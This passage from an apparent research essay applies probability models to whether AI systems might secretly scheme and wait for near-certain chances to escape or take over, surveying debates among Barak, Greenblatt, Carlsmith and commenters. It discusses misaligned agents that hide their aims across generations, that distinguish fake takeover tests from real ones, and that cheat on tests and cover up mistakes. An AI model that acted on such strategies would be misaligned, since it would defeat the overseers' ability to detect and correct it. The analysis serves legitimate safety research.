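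Someone who expected so little scheming can't learn much from its absence. To compare the two researchers, suppose Greenblatt had also started with a 25 percent chance that the later AIs would scheme. If he gave current models a 2 percent chance of scheming, and any scheming in them meant that the later ones would scheme too, then a, the chance that current models scheme if later ones will, could be at most 0.02/0.25, or 0.08. Finding no scheming, even with perfect detection, would then lower the 25 percent only to about 23 percent.

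Greenblatt's remarks also give some idea of d. He had expected that if the more capable model schemed, there was a two-thirds chance it would do so ineptly, with strategies much dumber than its best work, and a one-third chance it would be fairly competent. If overseers caught all the inept schemers and half of the competent ones, d would be 0.83. He is less sure that anyone would notice very rare misconduct. His example is serious attempts to cover up mistakes, which people had seen in an earlier version of Mythos Preview and which might persist at a very low rate.

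| Assumed a | Assumed d | Chance of scheming after silence, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 6% |
| 0.52 | 0.90 | 15% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.08 | 0.83 | 24% |

The second row matches the 2025 post, and the last is a reconstruction of Greenblatt's position. Most of the difference between them comes from the value of *a*. People who hold these two positions could agree on everything today's models have done and on how well humans can monitor them, and still draw very different conclusions.

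Greenblatt did become more optimistic for other reasons. He lowered by "a decent amount" his estimate of the chance that AIs will scheme before AI fully automates AI research, mostly because he now thinks they are less likely to use "neuralese" (long internal reasoning never put into readable words) before then. Current models also hide their cheating less often, and admit it more readily when asked, than he had expected from models that cheat this much.

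Greenblatt was unpleasantly surprised that companies released models that obviously cheat on their tasks. He had expected them not to, because he thought the problem would be fairly easy to train away or mitigate. He now thinks misalignment is technically easier to deal with at a given level of capability than he had believed, but that AI companies and the rest of the world are doing a worse job of dealing with it.

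## Whether the evidence carries over to near-certain success

Developers study today's models partly to predict what later models would do with a much better chance of success. So far, the engineers' evidence has helped them judge whether a series of agents is misaligned. If the company is about to release an agent that believes it has a 95 percent chance of escaping, the engineers also need to know whether it would try. A misaligned agent might still hold back if its threshold were 99 percent.

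### Predicting an attempt at 95 percent

Take the five silent generations again, with full detection, a shared threshold and a highest q of 0.40. If π is the engineer's starting probability of M, her probability that an agent with q = 0.95 would defect is now

π × (F(0.95) − F(0.40)) / (1 − π × F(0.40))

The numerator is the probability that the series is misaligned with a threshold between 0.40 and 0.95, and the denominator is the probability of a silent record. If she starts with a 50 percent probability that the series is misaligned and considers all thresholds equally likely, her answer falls from 47.5 percent before the first release to 34 percent after the fifth.

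Nearly all of that fall comes from her estimate of M, which drops from 50 to 37.5 percent. She still sees a 92 percent chance that the agent would act at 0.95 if it is misaligned, down from 95 percent at the start.

Now suppose she expects misaligned AIs mostly to wait until success is nearly certain, with F(q) = q⁴. Half of them would then have thresholds above 0.84. Her answer falls only from 40.7 to 40.0 percent, so she has learned almost nothing from five years of good behaviour about the agent she is about to release.

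| Where most thresholds lie | Before the first release | After five silent generations, shared threshold | After five silent generations, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, F(q) = √q | 48.7% | 25% | 5% |
| Evenly spread, F(q) = q | 47.5% | 34% | 21% |
| High, F(q) = q⁴ | 40.7% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Whether the generations share a threshold matters a great deal in the first two rows and not at all in the third.

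The record gives her little evidence about which row she is in. If the series is misaligned, seeing no defection up to 0.40 is 1.6 times as likely with mostly high thresholds as with evenly spread ones, which is modest evidence for the third row over the second. It is no evidence about how the thresholds above 0.40 are distributed. Suppose she is sure that 40 percent of misaligned agents would have acted by then. If the rest all have thresholds between 0.40 and 0.95, her answer is 37.5 percent. If they all have thresholds of 0.99, her answer is zero, and she should worry about the agent after this one instead. She has to get the shape of F from somewhere else, such as her views on how a misaligned AI would weigh failure against waiting.

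The starting probability matters too. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, attributes to Yudkowsky the view that an AI takeover is more than 98 percent likely. Someone who started at 98 percent for M would go from 93 to 89 percent with evenly spread thresholds, and from 80 to 79 percent with mostly high ones. The two sides would therefore still disagree widely after seeing the same five generations, even if they agreed about F.

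### How many models fall in between

Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks developers won't have to extrapolate so far. In a September 2025 response to the book, he objected to its sharp line between Before and After. AI skills have improved continuously and pass human level at different times, so he expects a long series of models with gradually rising abilities and responsibilities. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he suggests that people may recognise artificial general intelligence only in retrospect, as they do recessions.

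Yudkowsky and Soares compared AI development to testing a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before giving him control of the country. Barak's version has many Bobs. One does an intern's work, a later one manages a team of other Bobs, and still later ones might be the real mayor of a town and the governor of a province. The last Bob could come as a surprise only if all the earlier ones had seemed perfectly helpful. Barak considers this possible but very unlikely, and expects increasingly large failures along the way.

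The number of Bobs depends on the width of the middle band. With a slope of k = 1, successive releases might have chances of success of 10, 23, 45, 69, 86 and 94 percent. With k = 8, the release after the one at 10 percent would be at 99.7 percent. Suppose a misaligned series has accurate beliefs and attempts a takeover as soon as one of its releases reaches the shared threshold. Only a failed first attempt would give people a warning.

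| Middle band | Thresholds | Chance that a misaligned series fails at its first attempt | Chance of defection at 0.95 after silence through the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, last release at 86% | Evenly spread | 42% | 8% |
| Wide, last release at 86% | Mostly high | 14% | 18% |
| Narrow, only release at 10% | Evenly spread | 9% | 45% |
| Narrow, only release at 10% | Mostly high | 0.3% | 41% |

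Barak's optimism about warnings fits the first row best. The second row gives less reason for optimism, because in most misaligned series the first attempt to defect would succeed, even with many intermediate models. The reassuring figures in the last column come from cases where people release an agent with an 86 percent chance of successful defection and survive.

According to Barak, one reason to expect a wide band is that people will have AI too, so their defences and control research should improve along with the models. Suppose the slope would be 4 if defences did not improve, but better defences cancel three quarters of each gain in capability. The effective slope is then 1, and about four generations fall in the band instead of one. This requires people to use their AIs for defence, and to trust them enough to do so.

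Critics who commented on Barak's response expected a narrower range of capability in which an AI's chance of success is well away from both 0 and 1. One thought the range was so small that a new model might skip it. Another agreed that progress would be continuous but expected it to be too fast for an AI to seize its developer's data centre, get caught and be shut down before another AI succeeded. This commenter said that repeated incidents of that kind would give people several opportunities to learn.

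Progress has sped up since that exchange. Barak assumed that the length of the tasks AIs can do would roughly quadruple every year, but METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies a tenfold yearly increase. At GPT-5's slope, this faster growth cuts the time needed to cross the middle band for a given task from nearly four years to 28 months.

Barak allows that AIs that train their own successors could produce a real singularity, but saw no sign of one in 2025. In an optimistic example, one model takes eight months to train and each successor takes half as long as the model before it, so the whole infinite sequence would be over in 16 months. There would be many intermediate models, but people could study only the first few at anything like their present pace.

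### Concealing an aim for many generations

A wide band produces warnings only if misaligned AIs do something that people can see. Barak argues that AI systems aren't perfect at anything, so it would be strange if they hid their intentions perfectly while still failing at other work. If each of ten generations had a 10 percent chance of giving itself away, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be about 35 percent. If each had a 30 percent chance, it would be about 3 percent.

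An agent that is waiting to defect may have very little to hide. It only has to avoid acting too soon, which takes judgement and consistency more than stealth. Random variation in its choices or a readable scratchpad could still expose it.

One commenter described an AI whose estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act when that estimate reaches 23 percent. If the company can trick the AI into overestimating its chance by five points, the AI will act on day 18, when its real chance is 18 percent. The company then has an 82 percent chance of surviving with a misaligned AI to study, though the commenter wasn't sure what experiments would fix the misalignment.

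Barak replied that this AI cares only about escaping and taking over, and that it is alone. An AI with other aims would have reasons to act earlier. If it already ran a decent-sized company, for instance, it could use the company for its own ends. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, it would instead keep pretending to be aligned so that a successor could take over the world. Their defenders answer that revealing its aims this early would be stupid, and that the AIs they worry about won't be stupid. The two sides disagree about F. Barak expects aims that are worth acting on at modest odds, while the defenders expect aims for which almost any early move loses more than it gains.

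The other part of the reply is that there will be many AIs. Barak argues that even if every copy from every developer calculated its chances correctly, overseers would detect some of those that tried to defect. The number of AIs can matter a lot even when most thresholds are high. With F(q) = q⁴, an agent at q = 0.40 has a 2.6 percent chance of acting. If agents' thresholds were independent, the chance that at least one would act is 23 percent with ten agents and 93 percent with a hundred. If none of the hundred acted, the engineer's answer at 0.95 would fall from 40.7 percent to under 6 percent.

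Copies of one model don't provide this independence, and models from different developers may provide little of it. If thresholds were as correlated as the errors Gorbett and colleagues found across model families (0.26), even a very large number of agents would be equivalent to only about four independent ones under Kohli's formula. Observing no defections from four agents leaves the answer at 39 percent. The many-agents argument therefore depends on AIs wanting different things, and nobody has measured how much their wants differ.

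The agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 give some support to Barak's expectation that failures will come early, although they are weak evidence about motive. But people might not learn from such failures. A commenter described a cycle in which a company notices a problem, invests too little in solving it, applies a patch that makes the problem rarer and harder to see, and then builds a more capable model. Barak accepts that this could happen. On this view, humanity could fail to make AI safe despite having many chances.

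### Crossing the gap in steps

Another reply to Barak was that methods developed in Before must still work in After, even if the transition is smooth.

Another commenter conceded that an AI might attempt a takeover with a 10 percent chance of success because it expected stronger AIs to overtake it. That attempt would be a useful warning and would reveal an agent willing to act at those odds, but it wouldn't show how an AI would act with a 95 percent chance. Developers who then trained such agents not to try would have dealt with the impatient ones, but they still wouldn't have observed what an agent that waits for better odds would do.

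*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes a similar case with examples from engineering and war. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during the months without gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience of earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but it couldn't reproduce that flight on Earth. The probe's continuous progress towards Mars didn't prevent the failure.

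The essay's other examples concern scale. A shoe company can try many shoe designs but still get only one chance to survive as a business. France fought many engagements in 1940, but after losing the campaign it could not go back and extend the Maginot Line. Similarly, developers might detect and correct thousands of small defections but still get only one chance with the first AI that could take over.

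Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* accepts that some tries are critical but questions how much follows from this. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a first critical try, because the water could contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because that is so unlikely. An experiment near a supervolcano might also be a first critical try. The level of concern should depend on the probability of failure, which people can sometimes make low by working first in safer settings that are similar enough, as they did for the moon landing.

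The dispute is about whether developers can learn enough from the safer settings. The moon landing and Mars Observer show that engineers sometimes can and sometimes can't, but these examples don't tell us how likely it is to work for AI. Both are also easier cases in one respect, because spacecraft hardware can't deliberately behave well in a test to get launched. Carlsmith puts particular weight on the possibility that AIs will actively work against people's efforts to learn about their motives.

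*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a way to avoid one large leap in capability. Developers would first build AIs that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take a person about a year. Those AIs would build slightly more capable successors, which would then do the same. No generation would have to align anything vastly smarter than itself, and the work put into oversight would grow along with capability.

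According to the post, AIs near the start of this chain might be able to seize power. But to do so they would have to break their instructions in the middle of a research task much like the ones they trained on. If an AI acts mainly from habits it learned on similar tasks, it may not treat the situation as new just because it has a 95 percent chance of success. This is an argument that M is unlikely, and it offers no reassurance about an AI that is already comparing its chance of success with a threshold.

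A commenter objected that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Developers can check whether a model has altered the tests for its code, but it is much harder to check whether its proposed change to another AI will make that AI more trustworthy or just better at avoiding oversight.

A chain of small steps can also fail gradually. If each of 20 handovers has an independent 99 percent chance of preserving alignment, the chance that all of them succeed is 82 percent. At 95 percent each, it falls to 36 percent. The hope in the post is for a "basin" in which partly aligned AIs build more aligned ones and so repair earlier mistakes. Errors would then shrink from one generation to the next, and multiplying the chances this way would be too pessimistic.

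### Whether motives stay the same

The predictions so far assume that the agent with a 0.95 chance of success has the same motives as its predecessors, or at least motives drawn from the same distribution. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI's mind may change considerably as it becomes a superintelligence, and that if it builds smarter successors, the successors' internals will probably differ from the ones researchers have studied.

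The problem has been compared to relying on Newton's physics for a journey near the speed of light. The theory had made a huge number of correct predictions, and the only hints that it would fail were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Someone who counted successful predictions would have been very confident and would have missed the destination.

The engineer can allow for this with a probability r that training has changed the motives of the new agent so much that the old record no longer applies. Her answer is then a mixture of the answer from the record and the one she started with. Suppose the earlier generations were so reassuring that she would put defection at 0.95 at only 2 percent if nothing had changed. With evenly spread thresholds and r = 0.2, the answer is

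0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 47.5% = 11%

Even a perfect record could not bring it below 9.5 percent. To get below that, she needs evidence about the new agent itself or a reason to think r is small.

Barak thinks r should be small between neighbouring models. The inclination to act covertly may grow, shrink or stay the same from one model to the next, but it should change gradually enough for people to notice. He especially doubts the book's story, in which a capable AI acquires its own goals during a single 16-hour run on 200,000 chips, because that run is small compared with all the training before it. A commenter replied that tests catch only some kinds of misalignment, so models could look more aligned with every release while the kinds that nobody can test for got worse.

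With evenly spread and separate thresholds and stable motives, the answer after five silent generations was 21 percent. It rises to 34 percent if the thresholds are shared, or if they stay separate but r is set to one half. It rises to 40 percent if the thresholds are mostly high, and adding either of the other changes then makes no noticeable difference. The width of the band also affects the answer, because it determines how high q can get before the engineers have to make their prediction.

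### Evidence that could change minds

Barak asked what results from current AIs would change Yudkowsky and Soares's expectations. A commenter sympathetic to the book proposed nearly zero failures on every safety test within a model's abilities, including tests for lying in its reasoning and deleting people's code. Such results would substantially change the commenter's expectations, though probably not the overall conclusion.

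But a misaligned AI with a high threshold for defecting should also score near zero. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming expects the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero by default, as models get better at recognising tests and developers train against whatever misbehaviour they see. The co-author expects this to look like progress.

Barak says that evidence for the other side would include AIs that began to behave completely strategically after passing some level of capability, or a new method that produced ever more intelligence without more computing power. *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book, points out that the book's central claim covers only AI built with something like today's methods and understanding. If researchers could read a model's internals well enough to predict confidently what the next generation would do, that generation would fall outside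 the claim. The researchers would also have an estimate of r that didn't depend on behaviour.

The most direct evidence would come from an agent that wrongly believed it had a 95 percent chance of success. Carlsmith notes that developers can separately measure a model's ability to tell fake opportunities from real ones in safe settings. If a model consistently failed to tell them apart, its restraint when offered a fake 95 percent chance would test the part of F that a record up to 0.40 can't cover.

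Carlsmith thinks it will be difficult to test very capable AIs with faked opportunities to take over. It may be much easier for an AI to check how far technology has advanced than for its developers to fake decades of progress, so the AI could wait for an advance that no test could imitate. It couldn't wait forever, though, because people would use that time to make a takeover harder.
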